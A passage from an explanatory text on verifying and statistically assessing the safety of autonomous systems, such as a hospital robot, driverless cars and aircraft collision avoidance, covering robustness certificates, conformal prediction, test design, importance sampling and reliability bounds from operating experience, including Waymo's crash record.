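can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q, and R is a straight-line distance in the space of all pixel values. Suppose 9,940 of 10,000 noisy copies come out as "person". Then q is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, R is 0.58. In a small image with 3,072 colour values, that allows a change of about 2.7 steps out of 255 in every value at once.

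The 0.99 is a share of the noise the tester added, and the 99.9% refers to repeated draws of that noise. Neither is a probability about patients or corridors. If a supplier issues 10,000 such certificates, up to about ten may be false on average. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, so the robot has to label many noisy copies of each frame while it drives.

As with other proofs of robustness, a certified answer can still be wrong. A change in the lighting doesn't invalidate the certificate for any particular picture, but it changes how many of the new pictures can be certified and how many of the certified answers are right.

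### Coverage on average

*Conformal prediction* gives guarantees about new pictures rather than altered copies of old ones. Suppose the network estimates the distance to each person. If an estimate is too high, the robot will brake too late. The hospital records 999 encounters, measures the true distance once in each, and ranks the errors from the largest underestimate to the largest overestimate. If the 990th is an overestimate of 0.4 metres, the robot subtracts 0.4 metres from every future estimate. In a new encounter, the person will then be no closer than the corrected estimate with at least 99% probability.

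The proof assumes that the next encounter and the 999 old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the 990 smallest with probability at least 990/1,000. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so the guarantee also holds for a bad network, which will need a larger correction.

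The 99% is an average over encounters, so coverage can be much lower for a small group. If 5% of the people in the corridor use wheelchairs, the correction could be large enough for everyone on foot but only 80% of wheelchair users and still average 99%, since 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 80% = 99%. The hospital can calibrate separately for wheelchair users if it has recorded at least 99 encounters with them, but it can't do this for every combination of person, posture and lighting. The 99% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky set of 999 encounters might get 98.5% coverage for as long as it uses that set.

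Exchangeability fails when new encounters differ systematically from the old ones. If the hospital calibrates in summer and the corridor is dark by four o'clock in December, large errors become more common and the new error is no longer equally likely to take every rank. The stated confidence of a conformal monitor can't be trusted after such a shift. Li and colleagues give exchangeability as an example of an assumption that links offline data to a real machine. Consecutive frames from one encounter can't stand in for separate encounters either, because their errors tend to be correlated.

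### Combining evidence about components

A whole robot needs several kinds of evidence at once. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions into one claim about a system. Each component has a *contract*, which states what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. Suppose one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂. The chance that either fails is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), so both hold with probability at least

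p₁ + p₂ − 1

This rule is valid however strongly the failures are correlated, so it avoids the error of multiplying failure rates as if the failures were independent. However, the tool multiplies the confidence levels, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent.

The main case study is a simplified emergency braking system that must keep a car more than five metres from the one in front. The system takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. Vin and colleagues assumed that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. They proved formally that if two of the three readings are accurate to within 0.1 metres, so is the median. The proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, so they could use all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%.

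The distance estimate was accurate with probability at least 95.59%. Combined with an assumed 99% for the brakes, this gave 94.59% for the whole car, at 99.8% confidence. The tool passed 91.55% within 15 minutes when it used the assumptions about the sensors, while testing without them took eight hours to reach that figure.

In a second study, a simulated drone had to fly along a wall in wind. The proof covered 53% of the situations, and 1,738 simulations of the rest produced no failures. The tool also counted as successes 1,980 situations that the proof covered, for a total of 3,718. This raised the lower limit on the success rate from 99.61% with testing alone to 99.81%, both at 99.9% confidence. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, whereas Vin and colleagues had spent a long time writing the car's by hand.

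These results are good evidence that the method makes better use of a fixed testing budget, but weak evidence about any real car. The "camera" was a program that added a little random noise to the true distance, so the study didn't test a neural network. The sensor guarantees and the 99% for the brakes were assumptions used in place of a manufacturer's data, and Vin and colleagues state that the guarantee is sound only for the simulated system. The 94.59% result would also be far too low for a real emergency brake, although the true figure may be higher because the rule for combining contracts allows for the worst case.

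### Doubt about the model

A hospital can be uncertain about which trip will end in contact, and also about whether it has the right model of the trips. More data doesn't reduce the first kind of uncertainty, because a robot that touches someone on one trip in 5,000 will keep doing so until somebody improves it. More data can reduce uncertainty about the model, for example by narrowing the range of plausible miss rates.

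*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by nesting one guarantee inside another. Its Markov model gives each step a range of probabilities wide enough to contain the true values with a stated confidence. A model checker then finds the worst result that any values in those ranges can produce. For the hospital robot, the inner guarantee might be that contact occurs on fewer than one trip in 1,000 if the network misses between one person in 20,000 and one in 5,000. The outer guarantee might be 95% confidence that the true miss rate lies in that range.

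When the robot moves to a new ward, the hospital collects data on new encounters and calculates the probability that the new miss rate still lies in the old range. If that probability is 60%, the hospital has much less reason to rely on the limit, but the risk of contact hasn't necessarily risen. Peper and colleagues proved their result for the lowest probability across the model's states. In practice they recommend the median, because some states have very little data. The median is more stable, but it can be high even when there is almost no confidence about the few states in which the robot approaches a patient on the floor.

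Doubt about the statistical model matters most when the promised risk is tiny. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the network's misses are independent, which would make ten in a row a 10⁻²⁰ event, and believes that otherwise the probability is 10⁻³. The engineer's overall probability is then about 0.01 × 10⁻³, or one in 100,000, and the 10⁻²⁰ adds almost nothing to it. To improve this estimate, the engineer would need to find out whether the misses come in runs, because measuring the miss rate per frame more precisely wouldn't help.

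## Testing: choosing cases and judging results

Testing is needed to find out whether the hospital robot's network misses some people in every frame. A test consists of an input, a run of the system on that input, and a judge that decides whether the result is acceptable. Software engineers call the judge an *oracle*. For the hospital robot, the input might be a corridor with a patient on crutches three metres ahead, and the oracle might be a program that checks whether the robot stopped before contact.

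### Judging a result

A judge is easy to build when someone can calculate the right answer, as with the stopping distance. For a photograph, someone first has to label the people in it. For some tasks, such as deciding how long the robot should wait behind a slow patient before trying to pass, nobody has written down a correct answer.

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) lists several partial substitutes. A reversal check undoes the operation, as when a tester decompresses a file and compares it with the original. A reasonableness check rejects results that cannot be right, such as a pedestrian who moves ten metres between two frames. A comparison check runs a second program on the same input and reports any disagreement.

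*DeepXplore* (2017) applied the comparison check to neural networks by searching for inputs on which several networks gave different answers, so nobody had to label the inputs in advance. But if all the networks fail to detect the patient on the floor, their answers match and the test passes despite the error.

A judge can also share a fault with the system it judges. BERT 2, a humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, hands a table leg to a person who is assembling a table. It should let go only when its sensors report that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. One requirement was that the robot hand over the leg if the person is ready. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) wrote a judge for their simulation that counted the person as ready only if the sensors reported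 it. The robot passed in all 446 simulated handovers where this requirement applied. When the team judged real handovers by watching the people, the robot failed in 10 of 98 because its sensors had not detected that the person was ready.

### Why nobody can test everything

A program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. For a program that adds three such numbers, it would take 2.5 trillion years. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of the small size used in the verification competition, and what a robot does may depend on many images in a row. IDA, a US research institute that advises the Defense Department, concludes that normal testing cannot cover every decision an autonomous system could face. Testers can run only a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and what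 they can conclude from the results depends on how they choose those cases.

### Covering requirements, code and neurons

One approach is to make sure that every requirement applies in at least one test. Webster and colleagues checked this for BERT 2 and found two gaps. In 100 trials with volunteers, everyone was ready to take the leg, so no trial showed whether the robot would keep hold of it if the person was not ready. In 500 simulations, the robot's hand never came within 10 centimetres of the person, so none tested the speed limit for close contact. A report that listed only failures would not have revealed either gap.

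*Code coverage* is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Low coverage reveals untested code, but even high coverage can miss bugs, because a line that works on one input may fail on another. Suppose the hospital robot estimates the time to contact by dividing a person's distance by the speed at which the gap is closing. Almost any test runs that line, but only a test with a closing speed of zero makes it fail. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost every picture runs the same lines of code with different numbers.

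*DeepXplore* proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a version of statement coverage for networks. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test pictures covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units. The measure distinguishes between sets of tests, but that doesn't show that sets with higher coverage find more faults.

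Tests that activate every unit in a network can still miss a fault. Consider the two-unit network checked by hand earlier, with output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The inputs (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) each activate a different unit, so two tests achieve 100% coverage. Both return 0.5, so neither shows that the claim that the output never exceeds 0.9 is false.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage revealed fewer faults and used less natural-looking pictures (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, 2020). Researchers have since proposed refined measures, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of them. A supplier who reports 95% neuron coverage has given the hospital very little evidence that the network detects patients.

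### Catalogues of scenarios

Testers can also choose cases by listing the situations a system will meet. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind for driverless cars, modelled on the human driving test. *Part II* (2026) applies it to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The test has 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. The types of collision these scenarios represent made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in one Michigan county in 2021.

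The team designed the cut-in cases from 11,701 real examples in recorded traffic. For each combination of distance and relative speed, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. They left out trivial cases and unavoidable crashes, and sampled the difficult cases most densely. The car drove each case three times and failed the whole scenario if it collided even once.

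Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios. It never hit a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but it hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere in about 79% of the tests. The team had deliberately favoured difficult cases, so the 79% is not an estimate of how often Autoware would hit such pedestrians on a real street.

Liu and colleagues chose enough cases to claim 95% confidence that a car that passes them all has the skill being tested. This figure relies on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and it is not a confidence level in the usual statistical sense. Another part of the study gives reason to doubt the assumption. Autoware got stuck in a roundabout when a second car entered, but only if the two cars were in a particular relative position.

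Accident records are another source of scenarios. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, reconstructed situations from a database of Chinese crashes and tested Baidu's Apollo driving system on them. A search algorithm chose the cases and covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing. However, records of human crashes may leave out mistakes that people rarely make. For example, the Autoware driving system stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on.

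### Searching for likely failures

A search uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used a search on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They looked for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

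Testers look for likely failures because some failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car, for instance, can swerve at the last moment and leave no way to avoid it. Suppose a hospital robot touches someone if a child sprints around a corner, which happens on one trip in 1,000. It also touches someone if three visitors step backwards at once. If each visitor has an independent one in 50 probability of doing so, the probability that all three do is one in 125,000, so engineers should fix the failure involving the child first.

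The search compares sequences by adding the logarithms of their steps' probabilities. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is the most likely one. The aircraft simulator modeled sensors, aircraft and pilots, and was too complicated to control directly. Instead, the search chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, the starting values that determine which "random" events follow. It built a tree of possible seeds and returned more often to branches that had scored well, while still trying some new ones.

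Lee and colleagues also ran the new system and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side, and searched for likely encounters in which only the new one failed. This comparison helps a regulator deciding whether to replace a system with a good record.

Failures may still exist even if a search for them finds none. The number of failures found isn't a failure rate, because a search that found 50 might have found 500 in the same system if it had run longer.

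### From failures to a failure rate

Testers can estimate how often a system fails by drawing test cases at random from its operational profile, a method Strigini and Littlewood call *statistical testing*. The share of tests that fail is a direct estimate of the failure rate. Such tests also tend to find the most frequent faults first, which makes repairs more worthwhile. But rare failures take a very long time to appear.

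*Importance sampling* reduces this time. Testers make dangerous cases more common, then weight each result by the case's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a child runs in front of the hospital robot on one trip in 1,000, and the robot touches the child one time in ten. If it never touches anyone else, the true rate of contact is one in 10,000 trips. A tester now changes the simulator so that a child runs out on half of all trips. In 1,000 simulated trips, about 500 include a child and about 50 end in contact. The raw rate is 5%, which is 500 times too high. But each contact has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

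50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

This is the correct rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 526,000 trips to estimate it as precisely.

The method works only if every kind of case that can end in contact has some chance of appearing in the test and the real-use probabilities are right. If the altered simulator never includes a patient lying on the floor, no weight can correct for that. If children actually run out on one trip in 200, each contact should have a weight of 0.01, and the true rate is five times the estimate. No one could detect this error from the 1,000 test results.

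### Training traffic to cause crashes

A driverless car meets many vehicles over many seconds, so it is hard to decide by hand which dangers to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make this choice. Most simulated cars behaved like those in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network made one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cut in. Nearly every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from, so the team removed these moments from the training data, skipping 99.78% of all time steps in the basic experiment.

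That experiment used a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. In natural simulated traffic, the car crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of the tests. To estimate a rate p to within 30% at 90% confidence, ordinary testing needs about

(1.645 / 0.3)² / p

tests, where 1.645 is the number of standard errors for 90% confidence. This comes to 190 million. In the trained traffic, the car crashed in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of the tests, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the estimate agreed with the natural one, and the team reached the same precision with 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer.

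Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware on two empty test tracks with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have needed a calculated 25 million and 21 million, about 10⁵ times as many.

The estimates are "unbiased" in that, on average, they equal the results in the team's simulated natural traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than the simulated ones, the estimate of real crashes will be wrong. The study varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, so it gives no crash rate for fog or snow.

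In 2026, Liu and colleagues, from the same group, applied the method to a simulated town. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, and its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times that of human drivers in Michigan. The tests also revealed the roundabout fault, which Autoware's developers then fixed. The software received the exact positions of all other road users, so the estimate leaves out any crashes that would have happened because the sensors missed someone. The estimate applies to a research system, not to commercial robotaxis, for which real road miles provide better evidence.

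### Checking the simulator

A simulator used to estimate crash rates needs to be calibrated against real crashes. Liu and colleagues based theirs on research into the causes of crashes. Their simulated drivers sometimes make errors, such as failing to notice a nearby vehicle, and the team adjusted how often these errors happened until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. With only human drivers, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

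This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had tuned the model towards real crash statistics. Predicting data not used in the tuning would be a better check. The match also concerns people driving among other people, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

Aviation engineers check their simulators against test flights. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how test pilots fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace, partly to validate the models used in simulation. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, went through two major rounds of these flights, and testers then flew it across the United States for nine months.

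The BERT 2 study shows what can happen when a team compares a proof, a simulation and an experiment. Webster and colleagues wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, or 60% in a laboratory. They obtained these results, in order:

| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First formal model | 99.9995% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with ten volunteers | 88 of 100 |
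| Corrected simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Formal model with measured sensor errors | 99.9995% |
| Corrected formal model | 88.0% |

The first formal model did not account for the robot dropping the table leg. The simulated robot dropped it in about a fifth of its attempts, so the team tested the real hand, which dropped it three times in 100. The simulator was also wrong, partly because it used placeholder values for physical properties such as the materials. The trials with volunteers then revealed sensor failures that the simulation had not reproduced. After the team corrected the simulator, one of its 500 runs exposed a fault that no volunteer had encountered. The robot's motion-planning program failed to respond in time, and the control software crashed.

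The formal model still gave a success rate of nearly 100% after the team put in the measured sensor errors, because it drew a new error for every reading and let the robot keep trying for up to 100 seconds. Drawing a new error each time is the same mistake as treating a camera's misses in successive frames as independent. In the trials, some volunteers pulled too gently for the pressure sensor to register, and repeated readings didn't help. When the team made each error last for a whole handover, the combined success rate for the pressure and location sensors was 0.929 × 0.969, or 90.0%. Including dropped legs and software crashes reduced this to 88.0%.

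The three final figures agree closely, but they are not independent, because the team had adjusted the simulator and the formal model to fit the trials. The trials alone give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 94% for the true success rate. That interval assumes the attempts were independent, which may not hold, since one volunteer accounted for four of the 12 failures. The comparison was more useful for exposing faults than for producing a precise final number. Farrell and colleagues list extending this approach beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem. A handover takes about a minute and has only a few known ways to fail, while a hospital delivery robot has many more.

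## Inferring reliability from operating experience

Every delivery the hospital robot makes is also a trial in real conditions. Suppose it has passed n people and touched none of them. If the probability of contact is p at each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can reject any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%, so the limit is the value for which

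(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so with 95% confidence p is below about

3/n

This is why the supplier needed 3,000 deliveries without a failure to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. To show that contact happens in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 encounters without contact. One robot that meets 20 people per trip and makes 30 trips a day would take 50 days to reach that number. To show a rate below one in a million, the hospital needs 3 million encounters without contact, which would take the same robot almost 14 years. A single contact raises the limit from 3/n to 4.74/n, so the hospital would then need about 47,000 encounters to make the one in 10,000 claim.

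### One failure in a billion hours

US and European aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Engineers translate this into a probability of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

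By the 3/n rule, showing that one system fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA, says that the equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

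Littlewood and Strigini also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of those bugs would take more than 300,000 years. The early bugs are found quickly because they cause frequent failures, while the remaining ones may hardly ever cause a failure. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

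The other shortcut is to let three separately written versions of the program vote. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on the assumption that such versions fail independently, and a feasible test can't show whether they do. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, joint failures would occur at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁵, a year of testing would probably not show any, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system is over 300 times more reliable than it is.

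Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the aviation target in about 16 months. A flight control system gets at least ten inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. Another option is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s prohibited assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, and relied on separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is often feasible.

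*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but notes that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

### Even odds

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a hospital may care more about the chance that the robot will run for the next year without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this kind of chance with *Bayesian inference*, which starts from a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the *prior*. Bayes' theorem then gives more weight to the rates that make the observations more likely, producing the *posterior*.

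Suppose an engineer knows nothing and gives every failure rate λ the same initial weight. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ clean hours the weight on λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). It survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over all rates gives

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a one-half chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of surviving a million.

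Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic, since it gives absurdly high failure rates as much weight as low ones. So they asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their first example, the engineer had to start out 46% confident that it would last that long. The test raised that confidence to 50%, so nearly all of it came from what the engineer already believed.

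Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about other sources of confidence in a system's reliability. If a company's development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the company knew nothing about the method at the start, the probability that the next system also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. Bridge builders can test a structure under a heavier load than it will ever carry, but software has no equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they judged that no problem yet qualified. That judgement is out of date for software like the seL4 kernel, but they also objected that a proof concerns a description of the product, and this objection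 still applies.

### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free bound to driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died in crashes for every 100 million miles that humans drove. A driverless car would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

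The calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include that knowledge through *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, but nobody can justify its exact shape for a new car. If the test produces few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of shape can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues require only one or two statements that an engineer can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below ε". They consider every prior that fits these statements and report the worst result.

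For a clean record, the worst prior is easy to describe. It puts the 90% exactly at ε, the highest rate the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above p, the rate the engineer hopes to rule out, where a bad system is hardest to detect. With θ for the initial belief, the final belief that the rate is no higher than p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

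n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The table applies the formula to the hospital robot, for a claim of fewer than one contact in 10,000 encounters, and to a car that has to match the human death rate. In both cases the engineers' goal, ε, is 100 times lower than the claimed rate.

| Belief beforehand that the goal is met | Clean encounters for the robot | Miles without a death for the car |
|---|---|---|
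| 10% | 52,000 | 476 million |
| 50% | 30,000 | 273 million |
| 90% | 7,500 | 69 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the test to a quarter of the length of RAND's, while weak evidence makes it longer than RAND's. The two methods give the same test length when the prior belief is about 50%. However, RAND's 95% is a confidence level, while the 95% here is a degree of belief about this particular car.

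No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim better than ε, because the engineer gave no reason to believe one. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death also raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. They assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. In the worst case a good car has exactly that rate, so even one death is strong evidence that the car is not good.

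### Where the prior belief comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for the 90%: simulation, verification of the car's simpler safety subsystems, and the record of similar systems developed in the same way. The record is the hardest to obtain. If a robot maker has built ten similar braking systems and all ten met the goal, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule gives a 92% chance that the next one will too. But the goal was one contact in a million encounters, so confirming it would have taken about 3 million encounters without contact for each system. Prior belief can therefore shorten the test of a new product largely because similar products are already in use.

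A system's design can also make a strong belief in its reliability easier to defend. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, describes a system with two channels. Channel A is complex and does the normal work. Channel B can only bring the system to a safe state, and is so simple that it may have no faults. If A fails dangerously on one demand in 1,000, and the probability that B has any fault is one in 1,000, the probability that the system fails dangerously on a given demand is at most one in a million.

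Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be wrong here, because a demand that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for the other. Multiplying channel A's failure rate by the probability that channel B has a fault avoids this error, since a faultless channel works on every demand, however hard. The assessor still has to add the probability of a shared cause, such as a requirement that the designers of both channels misunderstood. If that probability is 10⁻⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the shared cause. The hospital robot's braking rule could serve as channel B only if it had its own sensor instead of relying on the camera network.

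### Waymo's record

Driving the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation no longer looks impossible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week, a pace that would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

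Over those miles, Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes that injured somebody, regardless of who was at fault. Human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance, so the reduction is 82%. Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death fell by 95%, from about 58 to 3. The reduction in injury crashes varies by type:

| Type of crash with an injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
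|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's hub gives 95% confidence intervals for its rates. For the three serious crashes, the standard interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If we treat the 58 as exact, the true reduction lies between about 85% and 99%. Single cities give much weaker evidence. The hub shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where Waymo had none in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/n rule, that record only limits the rate to 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate there of 0.22, so it doesn't rule out that the cars are worse than people.

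The human comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same counties, including drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo weights the human crash rates to match the districts where its cars drive. It made the comparison itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The crash counts come from reports that the US road safety regulator requires, and Waymo publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

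Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human figure would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, but it relies on police reports to classify them and leaves a crash's status as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. Because the count includes only three serious crashes, even a few unclassified ones could change the percentage noticeably.

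Another objection is that a taxi with no driver, and sometimes no passenger, has fewer people in it to injure. Waymo makes the good point that crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo also has a fairly strong answer about old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models. The insurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent. Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day, because crash rates are higher late at night but the available figures for human mileage are annual averages. The record also doesn't cover snow, which is rare in all five areas.

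The record shows little about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately. It includes them in its serious-crash category, which contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. Even if none were fatal, the mileage would fall just short of RAND's 275 million, and if one was, the ordinary bound would require about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and rural roads.

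### Testing the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the system does not change. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software and hardware, because separating them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. The record therefore describes an average over past versions, and the next version to be released has no miles yet. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* applies the assumption strictly, so any update ends the count of operating experience. It does not allow a small change in exchange for slightly lower confidence, because software has many points where a tiny difference leads to completely different behaviour. A repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

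The calculations also assume that future use will resemble past use. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a car with 69 million miles without a death in one city would need after moving to another. If engineers are certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs none. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than it would need starting from scratch in a city where they had the original 90% belief. A belief about how the cities compare is a much weaker starting point than direct evidence that the car is safe in the new one.

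Independence fails when encounters come in groups. Suppose the robot meets each patient ten times and detects that patient either every time or never. Then 30,000 encounters count as 3,000 independent trials, and the limit on the rate of contact is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation for rare accidents in a large and varied fleet. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption and adds a separate probability that one failure follows another.

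Finally, someone has to notice and report the failures. If the hospital hears about only half of the robot's contacts because patients don't report light bumps, then 30,000 encounters without a reported contact support an upper limit of one contact in 5,000 encounters. Waymo has much less of this problem, because its cars carry many sensors and it has to report even minor crashes.

Some failures are harder to recognise than a crash. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets a car continue or makes it brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Many logs record that the monitor was wrong but not whether it braked needlessly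 or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that these coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The hospital should therefore log the robot's needless stops separately from its missed patients.

### Releasing in stages

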